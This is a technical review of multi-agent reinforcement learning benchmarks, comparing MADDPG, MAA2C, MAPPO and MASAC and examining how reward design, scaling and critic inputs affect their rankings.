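| Task | MADDPG | MAA2C | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener (particles) | −13.56 ± 1.73 | −10.71 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.30 |
| Spread (particles) | −141.70 ± 1.74 | −129.90 ± 1.63 | −133.54 ± 3.08 |
| 3s5z (StarCraft) | 12.04 ± 0.82 | 19.95 ± 0.05 | 20.39 ± 1.14 |
| corridor (StarCraft) | 5.85 ± 0.58 | 8.97 ± 0.29 | 17.14 ± 4.39 |
| 15x15-4p-5f (foraging) | 0.12 ± 0.06 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.70 ± 0.25 |
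| Tiny 4p (warehouse) | 0.54 ± 0.10 | 32.50 ± 9.79 | 49.42 ± 1.22 |

MADDPG came closest on the particle tasks, for which Lowe and colleagues had designed it. It learned almost nothing in the warehouse. Papoudakis and colleagues conclude that on most tasks it did worse than every other algorithm except COMA, an on-policy method whose critic also takes actions as inputs. They attribute this to bias in the gradient from Gumbel-Softmax, the approximation that lets MADDPG choose discrete actions.

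Gumbel-Softmax does not explain the warehouse results well, because the three Q-learning methods, which have no actor and don't need it, also did badly there. Five of the nine algorithms learn the value of actions (MADDPG, COMA and the three Q-learning methods), and none of them scored above 1.16 on any warehouse task. The other four learn only the value of states, and none of them scored below 6.54. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that action values are hard to learn when rewards are rare. Training length could also explain the gap, since the off-policy algorithms had only a tenth as many environment steps. But COMA had the full number and also did badly, though this may be because its advantage estimates were very noisy.

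On the VMAS tasks, by contrast, Bettini and colleagues report that MASAC, MADDPG and MAPPO performed best overall. They attribute this to the centralised critic, which all three have and the other six algorithms in the test lack. They present the results as learning curves and do not say where MADDPG ranks among the three.

Differences in which algorithms each study included do not fully explain the reversal in MADDPG's ranking. Six algorithms appear in both studies: MADDPG, MAPPO, its independent version IPPO, and the Q-learning methods IQL, VDN and QMIX. Among these six, MADDPG scored lowest on 13 of EPyMARL's 19 informative tasks but was in the top two on the VMAS tasks.

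The remaining differences between the studies leave several candidates:

- **Actions.** EPyMARL's tasks have discrete actions. VMAS offers continuous ones, so MADDPG ran in its native form while the Q-learning methods had to make do with discrete versions of the tasks. In both studies, the algorithms that had to adapt did badly, and Bettini and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the weak Q-learning results.
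- **Reward.** All of EPyMARL's tasks have a shared reward. VMAS contains tasks with shared rewards and tasks with individual ones, and the BenchMARL paper doesn't specify which kind these three use. If each agent received its own reward, a critic would have an easier job.
- **Frequency of reward.** Warehouse and foraging tasks pay rarely, and on these MADDPG's gap to MAPPO was widest.
- **Training length.** The extra steps for on-policy algorithms helped MAA2C and MAPPO in EPyMARL to an unknown extent.
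- **Code and settings.** The two libraries have separate implementations of MADDPG. EPyMARL grew out of a StarCraft codebase, while BenchMARL takes its components from TorchRL, a general library for single-agent and multi-agent learning.
- **Chance and choice of tasks.** Three tasks with three training runs each give nine runs per algorithm, and a different trio of tasks might have produced a different top group.

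Newer experiments on the first of these suggest that continuous actions are at most part of the answer. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) trained 8 or 32 simulated robots to reach their own goals around obstacles by applying continuous forces. It used twelve maps and three seeds, and measured the share of robots that ended at their goals. On maps with randomly placed obstacles, MAPPO reached 0.830, MASAC 0.281 and MADDPG 0.041. In mazes, the figures were 0.568, 0.105 and 0.027. MAPPO trained for 20 million steps and the other two for 2 million, but that difference doesn't look like the main cause of the gap, because MAPPO's average success rate had already passed 0.60 after about 3 million steps.

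Pshenitsyn and colleagues then looked for the cause of the poor results. Two features of their critic may have hurt performance. Its input was a long list of every robot's observations and actions, and it learned from the average of the robots' targets, although most of the reward in this environment is individual. When they gave each agent a separate critic and repeated the test with eight robots, MASAC's success rate rose from 0.26 to 0.44, while MADDPG's stayed at 0.00. Averaging was therefore probably part of MASAC's problem, but it can't fully explain MADDPG's. A variant with the same kind of deterministic actor, but a critic that receives only one agent's information, reached 0.77 in that test. MADDPG's failure there seems to come from its centralised critic, which Bettini and colleagues credit for its success in VMAS.

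*VolleyBots* (2025) found a similar result in drone volleyball, comparing five algorithms on three cooperative tasks with five seeds each. MAPPO and two other on-policy methods completed all three tasks, and MADDPG and QMIX did not. The paper's single-drone experiments showed the same split between on-policy and off-policy methods. This suggests that the off-policy methods had some trouble with drone control itself, even when no teamwork was required.

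### MAA2C and MAPPO, an even split

In the 2021 results MAPPO looks like the stronger of the two at first sight. It led all nine algorithms in the warehouse, and on some StarCraft maps its return was two or three times MAA2C's. On foraging and most particle tasks, however, MAA2C was slightly ahead. Counting the tasks on which each algorithm had the higher average, and leaving out the matrix games, gives this picture for the two studies that ran both:

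| Benchmark | EPyMARL: MAA2C higher | EPyMARL: MAPPO higher | PyMARLzoo+: MAA2C higher | PyMARLzoo+: MAPPO higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Warehouse | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other particle tasks | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| StarCraft | 0 | 5 | – | – |
| Overcooked | – | – | 3 | 0 |
| Pressure Plate | – | – | 0 | 2 |
| Image-based games | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

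Each study also has one tie, on a foraging task. The totals are level in both studies, so which algorithm looks better depends almost entirely on the choice of benchmarks. MAPPO would have won all eight comparisons in a test on StarCraft and the warehouse alone.

All wins count equally in this tally, but some mean very little. In Pistonball, an image-based game in which a row of pistons has to roll a ball along, MAA2C beat MAPPO by only 990.83 to 990.71. In Cooperative Pong, MAPPO beat MAA2C by 13.22 to −0.33, but QMIX scored 199.57, so neither MAPPO nor MAA2C had learned the game to any useful degree.

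At the other extreme is the Overcooked kitchen Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook works in a separate area with different things in reach. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained every algorithm on it for 100 million steps. MAA2C scored 487.80 ± 107.60 and MAPPO 0.30 ± 0.10. In another kitchen, Cramped Room, the two were nearly equal, at 286.80 and 280.00. The team earns a reward only when it delivers a soup, so a score of 0.30 means MAPPO's teams hardly ever delivered one. The gap shows that MAPPO's runs failed to learn the task, so it does not measure how much better MAA2C is at it.

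Whether a run succeeds on a task like this may depend heavily on luck. QMIX averaged 300 ± 300 in the same kitchen, which suggests that some of its runs learned the task and others scored nothing. If MAPPO had a 30% chance of success in each run, five runs would still all fail about 17% of the time. MAA2C's success may also be fragile, since EOI, which builds on MAA2C and encourages agents to behave differently from each other, scored only 1.60.

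The two studies agree on foraging and the warehouse, even though Papadopoulos and colleagues used harder tasks and different settings. On Tiny 4p, a warehouse task with four robots, MAPPO led 49.42 to 32.50 in the original version and 17.1 to 6.87 in the hard one. The agreement makes the pattern more credible than either study would alone. But the studies are not fully independent, because PyMARLzoo+ takes its MAA2C and MAPPO from EPyMARL. A weakness in EPyMARL's MAPPO that hurt it on foraging would affect both.

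MAPPO no longer ranked first in the warehouse results. Three algorithms that Papoudakis and colleagues had not tested scored higher than MAPPO in the hard version of Tiny 4p: MAT-DEC (27.85), CDS (27.37) and HAPPO (24.07). MAT-DEC's exact rank is uncertain because its score has an interval of ±19.71.

The order of MAA2C and MAPPO reverses between the studies only on Spread, the landmark-covering task. In 2021 MAA2C scored −129.90 and MAPPO −133.54, but the 95% intervals overlap, so the difference may not have been real. In 2025 MAPPO was ahead with four, five and eight agents. Its lead is clearest with five, at −1910.20 against −2312.56. With eight, even the 75% intervals overlap, and 95% intervals from the same data would be about twice as wide.

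If the reversal is real, it has several possible causes:

- **Team size.** The earlier particle tasks had at most three agents. MAPPO's limit on policy changes may matter more when each agent has more teammates who are changing too.
- **Training length.** Both algorithms had 20 million steps in 2021 and 10 million in 2025. Within each study they had the same number, so the tenfold rule for on-policy algorithms plays no part here.
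- **Settings.** Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each algorithm on one task per environment. Papadopoulos and colleagues kept EPyMARL's default settings for both, and say that preliminary tests showed no significant effect of tuning.
- **The score.** One study took the peak of the averaged learning curve, and the other averaged the best late policy of each run. Suppose two runs swing between returns of 6 and 10, one up whenever the other is down. Their average is always 8, so the first method gives 8, while the second gives 10. An algorithm with an unsteady learning curve looks better by the second method.

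Settings may also account for part of MAPPO's lead in StarCraft and the warehouse. On 3s5z, the StarCraft map used for tuning, MAPPO and MAA2C had almost equal returns (20.39 and 19.95). MAPPO's big leads came on maps that reused those settings, such as corridor and MMM2 (17.78 against 10.37). In the warehouse, MAPPO's return was 1.5 times MAA2C's on the tuning task, Tiny 4p, and about 2.5 times on the other two. MAPPO's settings may carry over better to new tasks, which would help someone who can't tune for each task but is a different advantage from having a better update rule. Alternatively, the tuning tasks may have happened to be easier for MAA2C.

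### MASAC and comparisons of all four

The three benchmark studies cover five of the six possible pairs of these algorithms. None compares MAA2C with MASAC, and their results against MAPPO can't be combined to rank the two. MASAC did about as well as MAPPO on the VMAS tasks, and MAPPO beat MAA2C in the warehouse, but these are different tasks, and MAPPO had no lead over MAA2C on foraging. Ranking MASAC above MAA2C on this basis would also mean assuming that MASAC can learn from rare rewards, although every algorithm with an action-value critic failed in the EPyMARL warehouse.

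*Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity* (February 2026) comes close to running all four algorithms together. Its nine baselines include MADDPG, MASAC and MAA2C, but instead of MAPPO it uses CMRM, which combines PPO under centralised training with a graph attention network, a type of network that learns how much weight to give to information from each neighbour. A gap between CMRM and MAA2C could therefore come from the network as easily as from PPO. The baselines also differ in how they control the lights, since MADDPG has a continuous action space. All nine were included for comparison with the paper's own algorithm, MA2B-DDQN. This design can help a traffic engineer decide whether the new method is worth trying, but it is poorly suited to ranking the baselines against each other.

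Other applied studies compare three of the four algorithms, and MASAC's ranking differs widely between them. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026), sellers set prices in a common market. MAPPO earned the highest profit, and MADDPG earned slightly less but was steadier and divided the profit more evenly. MASAC collapsed early in training and lost money on average. In *Collaborative Optimization of Multi-microgrids System with Shared Energy Storage* (2023), a study of electricity networks, the order was nearly reversed, with MAPPO last, behind MASAC, MADDPG and MATD3.

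Neither result transfers directly to a team with a shared reward, because the sellers compete for profit and the microgrid operators each have their own costs. In such settings, one agent can raise its score by lowering another's, so a method may do well by training agents to exploit their rivals, even if it is poor at training them to cooperate.

The ranking in the microgrid experiment may also depend on the settings the algorithms shared. To make the comparison fair, the experimenters gave all the algorithms the same network structure, learning rate and minibatch size, and gave the off-policy ones the same replay buffer. But a learning rate that suits MADDPG, which learns from a replay buffer, may be a poor choice for MAPPO, which learns from fresh batches. MAPPO's last place could be due to the algorithm or to the shared values, and the experiment didn't test a second setting that would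 show which.

*CAMAR* ranks MASAC well behind MAPPO and well ahead of MADDPG on both types of map. Across four studies, MASAC shared the lead once, beat MAPPO once, trailed MAPPO by a wide margin once and failed to learn once. It also has the least evidence of the four algorithms from tasks with a confirmed shared reward, and its results come from different programs under the same name, so its rank is the hardest to predict.

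## The same reward for every algorithm

Some of the conflicting rankings come from studies that used different rewards. The pricing study rewarded each agent with its own profit, while EPyMARL used a reward shared by all agents. A fair comparison should train all four algorithms on the same reward. Defining that reward involves several choices, and even the same reward can suit one algorithm better than another.

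### What has to match

Level-Based Foraging shows how many different rewards can share one name. Agents and food items have levels, and a group of agents can load an item if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Papoudakis and colleagues give a formula for agent $i$'s own reward:

$$r_i = \frac{f\,\ell_i}{F\,L}$$

Here $f$ is the level of the item, $\ell_i$ the level of agent $i$, $F$ the total level of all food in the episode, and $L$ the combined level of the agents that load the item. The rewards of all agents add up to 1 over a fully solved episode.

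Suppose three agents have levels 1, 2 and 1, and the food levels sum to 6. Agents 1 and 2 load a level-3 item together while agent 3 is elsewhere.

| Reward rule | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sum over the team | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Mean over the team | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The sum and the mean are both shared rewards, and with three agents the mean is a third of the sum. Giving each agent only its own reward creates a different game. Agent 2 earns 1/3 if it loads a level-2 item alone, but if agent 1 helps, agent 2 earns 2/9 and agent 1 earns 1/9. The team's total stays the same, while agent 2 loses a third of its reward.

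For this reason, *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes foraging as a mixed cooperative-competitive game, except in the variant where all agents must load every item together. In Papoudakis and colleagues' shared-reward version, the top score of 1.00 is consistent with giving each agent the sum of the individual rewards, because under the mean a team of two could not have scored above 0.5. *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) returned to individual rewards and, in some test tasks, subtracted 0.1 from an agent's reward for each failed attempt to pick up food. If all the food in an episode is worth 1, ten failed attempts cancel the reward for collecting all of it.

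Naming the simulator isn't enough to identify the reward structure either. Bettini and colleagues list shared, independent and global rewards among the tasks of both VMAS and the particle environment in their overview of BenchMARL.

Shaping terms, the extra rewards for intermediate steps, also have to match. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, trained MAPPO on Overcooked kitchens where only a three-onion soup earns the delivery reward of 20. The built-in shaping pays 3 for each ingredient put in the pot, 3 for fetching a dish and 5 for picking up the cooked soup, which adds up to 17 per soup. The original training code gives each of the two chefs the full 20 for a delivery, but Urgun and Gungor gave each chef 10. Shaping therefore made up 46% of the pair's total reward for a soup, instead of 30%. Two papers could both report "a delivery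 reward of 20 plus standard shaping" and still train with different proportions of shaping and delivery reward.

Clipping cuts off rewards beyond a limit, and its effect depends on whether it happens before or after the agents' rewards are added. If three agents earn 2, 0 and 1 in a step and the limit is 1, clipping the sum gives 1, but clipping each reward first and then adding gives 2. Urgun and Gungor clipped each agent's shaping reward, at 8 in Overcooked and 1 in foraging, but not the task reward.

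The rule for ending an episode affects both the score and training. Foraging episodes in the 2020 paper lasted at most 25 steps, while Urgun and Gungor allowed 50. Warehouse episodes last 500 steps by default, and a team that delivers at a steady rate would score twice as much in 1,000 steps.

The critic's training target at the last step also depends on how the algorithm treats the time limit. Suppose the critic estimates a further return of 0.5 when time runs out, and $\gamma = 0.99$. The target is $r$ if the algorithm treats the time limit as a real ending, and $r + 0.495$ if it treats it as an interruption. Either choice can make sense, but all four algorithms need to use the same one.

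### What dividing by three does

Using the mean reward instead of the sum in a team of three divides every reward and discounted return by three. The ranking of joint policies under the objective $J$ stays the same, but the choice can still affect training because each algorithm combines the reward with other quantities that do not shrink.

The effect is largest in MASAC with a fixed temperature. If $r_t$ is the team sum, training on the mean maximises the expectation of

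$$\sum_t\left(\frac{r_t}{3} + \alpha\sum_i \mathcal H_i\right) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_t\left(r_t + 3\alpha\sum_i \mathcal H_i\right)$$

where $\mathcal H_i$ is the entropy of agent $i$'s policy. The factor of 1/3 in front makes no difference to which policy is best, but the entropy bonus now weighs three times as much. In the earlier example with two actions worth 1.0 and 0.9, an agent with $\alpha = 0.1$ chose the better one 73% of the time. After division by three it does so only 58% of the time, and $\alpha$ would have to fall to 0.033 to restore the old behaviour.

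Automatic temperature tuning makes roughly this correction, because it adjusts $\alpha$ until the policy's entropy reaches a preset target. The starting temperature and the speed of adjustment can still affect early learning. Two MASAC implementations may therefore respond quite differently to the same change in reward scale.

Smaller rewards affect MAPPO's actor less, because the usual implementation normalises the advantages in each batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Advantages of 3, 0 and −3 become 1.22, 0 and −1.22, and so do advantages of 1, 0 and −1. The actor gets the same signal as before, and its entropy bonus keeps its relative weight. But the critic still learns targets that are a third as large. Its gradients shrink too, so a fixed limit on gradient size, such as the 0.5 that Urgun and Gungor used, takes effect less often.

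MAA2C in its basic form uses the raw advantage, so the actor's gradient shrinks to a third. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as cutting the actor's learning rate by the same factor. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust each step to the recent size of the gradients, undo most of this effect. However, they do not restore the balance between the advantage and the entropy bonus that Papoudakis and colleagues included in their MAA2C. The bonus gains weight, as it does in MASAC, but only in the actor's objective.

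MADDPG has no entropy bonus, but its critic targets shrink when rewards are averaged over agents instead of summed. If a team of three earns a summed reward of 3 at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the critic's estimates in a long episode climb towards 300, compared with 100 under the mean. The slope of $Q$ with respect to each action, which the actor learns from, also falls to a third. Any penalty on the actor's outputs, like the small regularisation term in EPyMARL's MADDPG, therefore has a larger relative effect. The exploration noise stays the same because it doesn't depend on the reward.

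Tuning all four algorithms on the sum of the agents' rewards and then switching to the mean would probably hurt fixed-temperature MASAC most and MAPPO least, even though the task stays the same. With thirty agents, the switch would divide the reward by thirty.

When team sizes vary, summing the agents' rewards favors larger teams merely for having more members. *s³* (2026), which trains teams of language-model agents to answer questions, avoids a sum for this reason. It also avoids an average, which would encourage each agent to solve the problem separately. Its team reward is based on the best member's result, minus a penalty for the share of the team's total text allowance that the team used. The penalty for a given share is the same at any team size.

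If a task gives the whole team a single reward, there is no need to choose between summing and averaging the agents' rewards. But if the environment returns a copy of that reward for each agent and the training code sums the copies, a team of three trains on three times the intended reward.

### Standardisation and the score

Reward standardisation subtracts the mean of recent rewards and divides by their standard deviation. It removes much of the difference in scale, so building it into the environment for everyone is a tempting solution. Papoudakis and colleagues instead let tuning decide, separately for each algorithm and environment. For agents that share weights, they selected these settings:

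| | Particles | StarCraft | Foraging | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAA2C | On | On | On | On |
| MAPPO | On | Off | Off | Off |
| MADDPG | On | Off | On | Off |

Each candidate combination had only three training runs, so chance may have decided some of these choices. Still, using one setting for all three algorithms would have moved at least one of them off its best-known configuration in every environment except the particle tasks. The table also shows that in the warehouse MAPPO ran without standardisation and MAA2C ran with it, so MAPPO's lead there does not isolate the effect of clipping and batch reuse.

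Standardisation can also change how policies rank, because it subtracts the mean reward. Suppose the average reward per step in foraging is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A step without reward then counts as −0.2. One team collects all the food in 20 steps and another needs 40. Both have a raw return of 1, but their standardised returns are 6 and 2. Since the episode ends when the food is gone, standardisation has added a penalty for slowness. In a warehouse episode of fixed length, every policy loses the same amount, so the ranking stays the same.

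Reward standardisation is an algorithm setting, like the learning rate. The environment's reward and the rule for which agents receive it are part of the task and stay the same for every algorithm. Standardising rewards for every algorithm, or for none, makes the setting equal but not its effect on each algorithm. Repeating the comparison with all rewards multiplied by, for example, 1/3 and 3 would show how much the ranking depends on reward scale.

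Evaluation should always use the raw return. If each algorithm were scored on rewards standardised by its own running mean, all of them would average close to zero, however good their policies were. The score should also exclude shaping terms. Urgun and Gungor, for example, trained agents with five reward designs and judged all of them by the undiscounted return on the original task.

### A test of who receives the payoff

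Changing the recipients of a reward can affect a ranking more deeply than changing its scale. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, a report from May 2026, tested this with twenty simulated environments about partners who both cooperate and compete, such as firms in a joint venture. At each step, every agent chooses how much to contribute, and the environment computes a payoff $\pi_i$ for each agent from all the contributions. A separate layer turns these payoffs into training rewards by one of three formulas:

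$$R_i^{\text{private}} = \pi_i$$

$$R_i^{\text{integrated}} = \pi_i + \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j + M_i$$

$$R_i^{\text{cooperative}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \pi_j$$

The weight $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, sets how much agent $i$ values agent $j$'s payoff. In the environment based on Samsung and Sony's LCD joint venture, Sony puts a weight of 0.86 on Samsung's payoff, and Samsung puts 0.64 on Sony's. $M_i$ is an extra term for trust, loyalty or reciprocity in the environments that model them.

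If three agents have payoffs of 6, 3 and 0, all weights are 0.5 and $M_i$ is zero, the private rewards are 6, 3 and 0. The integrated, or weighted, rewards are 7.5, 6 and 4.5. Under the cooperative formula, each agent receives the average, 3. The suite is mixed-motive (the agents' interests only partly overlap), and only the cooperative formula gives them a shared reward.

Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every mode without retuning them. In an environment about Apple's App Store, with three agents and seven seeds, they compared the best independent learner with the best learner that uses centralised training:

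| Training reward | Lead of the best independent learner |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Weighted | −1.7% |
| Average | −3.5% |

A benchmark that used only the private reward would have favoured independent learning, while one that used either of the other rewards would have favoured centralised training. Switching from the private to the weighted reward changed the leading group in 11 of the 20 environments.

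These figures compare only the best algorithm in each group, so they don't rank MAPPO against MADDPG or any other pair. The smaller leads may also be noise. In the set of five environments that includes the App Store one, centralised training led by 2.9% under the weighted reward, but the 95% interval ran from a 6.8% lead for centralised training to a 1.5% lead for independent learning.

Reward scale could also explain the results, since the algorithms kept their settings when the reward changed. Pant and Yu reject this explanation because the lead changes sign, whereas an effect of scale should be a steady shift. That argument is weak, because a steady shift can cross zero, and the three leads do fall steadily. A better reason to doubt the explanation is that, by the reward formulas, the average reward equals the mean of the private rewards for the same behaviour, yet these two modes gave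 the most different results. Overall scale is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, although the size of individual agents' rewards would still change if their payoffs were very unequal.

The most dramatic effect appeared in an environment about the Apache open-source project, with six agents (the suite's own overview lists five). Some training runs diverged, meaning that their results became undefined numbers. With 13 seeds per algorithm and mode, the counts of diverged runs were:

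| | Private | Weighted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| MATD3 | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| M3DDPG | 3 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |

M3DDPG is a variant of MADDPG that prepares each agent for the worst behaviour of the others. All three algorithms have deterministic actors. MASAC, whose actor is stochastic, converged under all three rewards in this environment. Across the five environments in the same group, however, 14 of 140 MASAC runs broke down, all under the weighted reward.

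Testing only with the average reward would have made MADDPG look unusable here, and testing only with the private reward would have revealed no problem. However, "converged" means little more than that the numbers stayed finite, since the returns of MADDPG and MATD3 under the private reward were about three times higher after a million steps than after 600,000.

Pant and Yu did not isolate the cause, but they name three candidates: the link between the agents' payoffs, a higher variance of the rewards, and larger rewards. Larger rewards don't explain the average mode well, because an average can't exceed the largest individual payoff. In a shorter test of the critic's learning rate, the same three algorithms diverged even under the private reward, which makes the cause harder to identify.

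So the table is good evidence that the reward can determine whether MADDPG trains at all with a given set of settings, but not that shared rewards generally make it diverge. In EPyMARL, MADDPG produced finite returns on all 25 shared-reward tasks, though many were poor.

### Individual rewards in foraging, warehouses and kitchens

The usual argument for individual rewards is that they give each agent more information about its own contribution. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (2022), a review, describes a trade-off in which individual shaped rewards speed up learning but encourage selfish behaviour, while shared rewards make it hard for an agent to tell which actions helped.

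The balance of this trade-off may differ between foraging and the warehouse. In foraging tasks that require every agent for every item, an agent's own reward is always a fixed fraction of the team's, so the agents' interests don't conflict. In other foraging tasks, agents can compete for food that one of them could load alone. In the warehouse, an individual reward would go only to the robot that delivers a shelf. Its teammates would not get the undeserved credit that a shared reward gives them, but they would also have no reason to clear an aisle for it.

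Comparing the foraging papers does not measure this trade-off, because they differ in much more than the reward, including the algorithms and episode length. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that a non-cooperative setting might help algorithms overcome the warehouse's rare rewards, but they tested only the shared version. Papadopoulos and colleagues also treat both environments as fully cooperative. This evidence does not show whether individual rewards would improve MADDPG's near-zero warehouse scores.

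Urgun and Gungor ran a more controlled test, though on shaping rewards in Overcooked. In one kitchen, a counter separates the two chefs, so one must pass ingredients to the other. The built-in shaping rewards only the chef who puts an ingredient into the pot. With MAPPO modified to learn from each agent's own reward, this shaping prevented cooperation. Splitting the same bonuses equally between the chefs made cooperation possible. More precise credit therefore isn't always better, because here it rewarded the chef who acted last and not the one who had made that action possible.

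These two versions are identical if the algorithm adds all rewards into one team total. This can make comparisons across codebases misleading. One MAPPO implementation may keep the agents' rewards separate while another adds them up, and a MADDPG critic may learn from their average, as it did in Pshenitsyn and colleagues' experiments. They would learn from different rewards even though they run on the same environment file.

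### One reward or several

One argument for a single shared reward is that a Dec-POMDP has one reward function for the whole team, so giving agents different rewards changes the problem. Using a single reward also takes less work and leaves less room to search for a version that favours a new method. Agents can still learn well from it. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which trains every agent in a language-model team on one collective signal, cites earlier StarCraft results in which independent PPO with shared weights, trained on the team reward alone, matched methods that estimate each agent's contribution.

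Comparing algorithms under several rewards can show how much their ranking depends on the reward. The reversals Pant and Yu found suggest that a published ranking may not apply to a system with different incentives. For example, a ranking from a shared-reward benchmark might not hold for a traffic authority that rewards each junction for its own queue.

The first argument is stronger for ranking these four algorithms as cooperative learners. The main comparison should use one shared reward, chosen before the results are known, and score every algorithm by the raw team return. Other rewards are useful as additional tests for different questions. Multiplying the shared reward by a positive constant leaves the best joint policy unchanged, so if rescaling changes the ranking, the likely cause is a mismatch between the reward's scale and the algorithms' settings.

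Training on individual rewards changes the agents' incentives and gives them extra information about which agent earned which reward. The team return can still serve as the score, but every algorithm should get the same individual rewards. If only MAPPO gets them and it beats MADDPG, the extra information may explain the win.

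## Equal observations, critic inputs and action spaces

Algorithms that train on the same reward can still receive different information. In a fair comparison, the actors' inputs have to be identical because they determine which policies a team can follow. The critics' inputs matter only during training, and they differ by design across the four algorithms. The action space is a separate problem because MADDPG needs continuous actions, while most of the benchmark tasks discussed so far have discrete ones.

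### What the actors receive

Robots that observe a 5×5 patch of the warehouse have an easier task than robots that observe a 3×3 patch. Few experimenters would give two algorithms different patch sizes, but differences in memory, agent identifiers and action masks are easier to overlook.

An actor's memory depends on its network. In Yu and colleagues' code, an actor can use the latest observation, a stack of recent observations, or a recurrent network's running summary of the episode. All four algorithms can use any of these. If MAPPO has a recurrent actor and MADDPG doesn't, part of the gap between their results comes from MAPPO's ability to remember things like where a shelf was.

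An agent identifier is a number that distinguishes otherwise identical agents. Papoudakis and colleagues add it to the inputs of both actor and critic whenever agents share weights. Without it, two agents with the same observation have the same policy. Suppose two particles start at the same point between two landmarks and should cover one each. Stochastic actors sometimes split up by chance, but deterministic actors like MADDPG's choose the same landmark unless exploration noise separates them. Omitting the identifier from every algorithm would therefore give them all the same inputs but probably hurt MADDPG most.

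An action mask marks which actions are currently possible. A StarCraft unit, for example, can attack only enemies within range. MAA2C and MAPPO need the mask when the actor chooses an action and when the algorithm computes that action's probability. MADDPG and MASAC also need it for the next actions in the critic's target. Without the mask in the target, the critic learns from actions that are impossible in the environment.

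Yu and colleagues compared actors with unequal inputs in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They tested MAPPO against SAD, a Q-learning method whose agents also receive the actions their teammates considered best at earlier steps. Even without this information, MAPPO did as well or better in most settings. The mismatch makes its result more impressive, but the size of the gap in scores doesn't measure the difference between the learning methods.

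### What the critic receives

For StarCraft, Yu and colleagues compared several inputs to MAPPO's critic:

- **Concatenated observations** join all the agents' observations into one list. The list grows with the team and omits anything that no agent observes.
- **The environment state** is a summary from the simulator, with each unit's health and distance from the map's centre. It lacks the agent's identifier, its available actions and its distances to other units.
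- **The agent-specific state** adds the agent's own observation to the environment state.
- **The pruned agent-specific state** is the same without the features that appear twice.

IPPO's critic receives only the agent's own observation. The critics in MADDPG and MASAC can use that observation or a broader input, such as all agents' observations, but they also receive the joint action. If ten agents each have an observation of 80 numbers, concatenating the observations gives 800 numbers. If each agent has five possible actions, one-hot encoding every agent's action adds another 50.

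The concatenated list worked poorly, especially on maps with many agents. The environment state did better but fell short on the harder maps, probably because of the missing local details. Both agent-specific versions did well. These are median win rates in percent over six seeds, after full training (up to 10 million steps on most maps) and after a shorter budget taken from an earlier paper:

| Map | IPPO, full | Agent-specific, full | Pruned, full | Agent-specific, short | Pruned, short |
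|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 |
| 10m vs 11m | 93.0 | 96.9 | 96.9 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| MMM2 | 86.7 | 87.5 | 90.6 | 28.1 | 51.6 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 82.8 | 63.3 | 84.4 | 18.8 | 75.0 |
| 27m vs 30m | 69.5 | 85.9 | 93.8 | 89.1 | 93.8 |

After full training, the final win rate of MAPPO with the pruned input was within four points of IPPO's on 22 of the 23 maps. The exception was 27m vs 30m, whose team of 27 agents is by far the largest in the table. On most of these maps, then, it is hard to tell from final win rates whether the critic was centralised.

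The choice of input may matter more for learning speed. On 3s5z vs 3s6z, removing duplicate features raised the win rate after short training from 18.8% to 75.0%. The standard deviation was over 35 points for both versions, so six seeds are too few to establish the size of the effect. But an experimenter who stopped training early could easily credit the algorithm for a gain that came from better features.

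In Hanabi, the centralised critic had a clearer effect. MAPPO's critic also received the agent's own cards, which the agent can't see. MAPPO averaged 23.89 points and IPPO 24.00 with two players, 23.77 and 23.25 with three, 23.57 and 22.52 with four, and 23.04 and 20.75 with five. Some of these averages may come from only three seeds, but the gap widened with every added player.

StarCraft units can die before the battle ends. A dead unit's observation consists of zeros and the unit's identifier, while the environment state still describes the battle. Yu and colleagues got better results when they replaced the critic's whole input for dead units with zeros and the identifier. They suggest that the critic otherwise has to learn from unusual inputs that make up only about 20% of the data. Two papers that both describe their critic's input as "agent-specific" may therefore differ in what the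 critic receives after a unit dies.

### Why a centralised critic may not help

It seems natural that a critic with more information should produce better teamwork. Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this doesn't follow. Let $h_i$ be agent $i$'s history of observations and actions, and $\mathbf{h}$ the histories of all agents. Once both critics have learned correct values, a decentralised critic's estimate is the average of the centralised one's over what the teammates might have observed and done:

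$$Q_i(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]$$

The actor doesn't know its teammates' histories when it acts, so it has to average over them. The expected gradient is the same whether this averaging happens inside a decentralised critic or over many actor updates with a centralised critic.

The Climb Game illustrates this. Each of two agents picks one of three actions, and both receive the payoff:

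| | Agent 1 picks A | Agent 1 picks B | Agent 1 picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks A | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks B | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks C | 0 | 0 | 5 |

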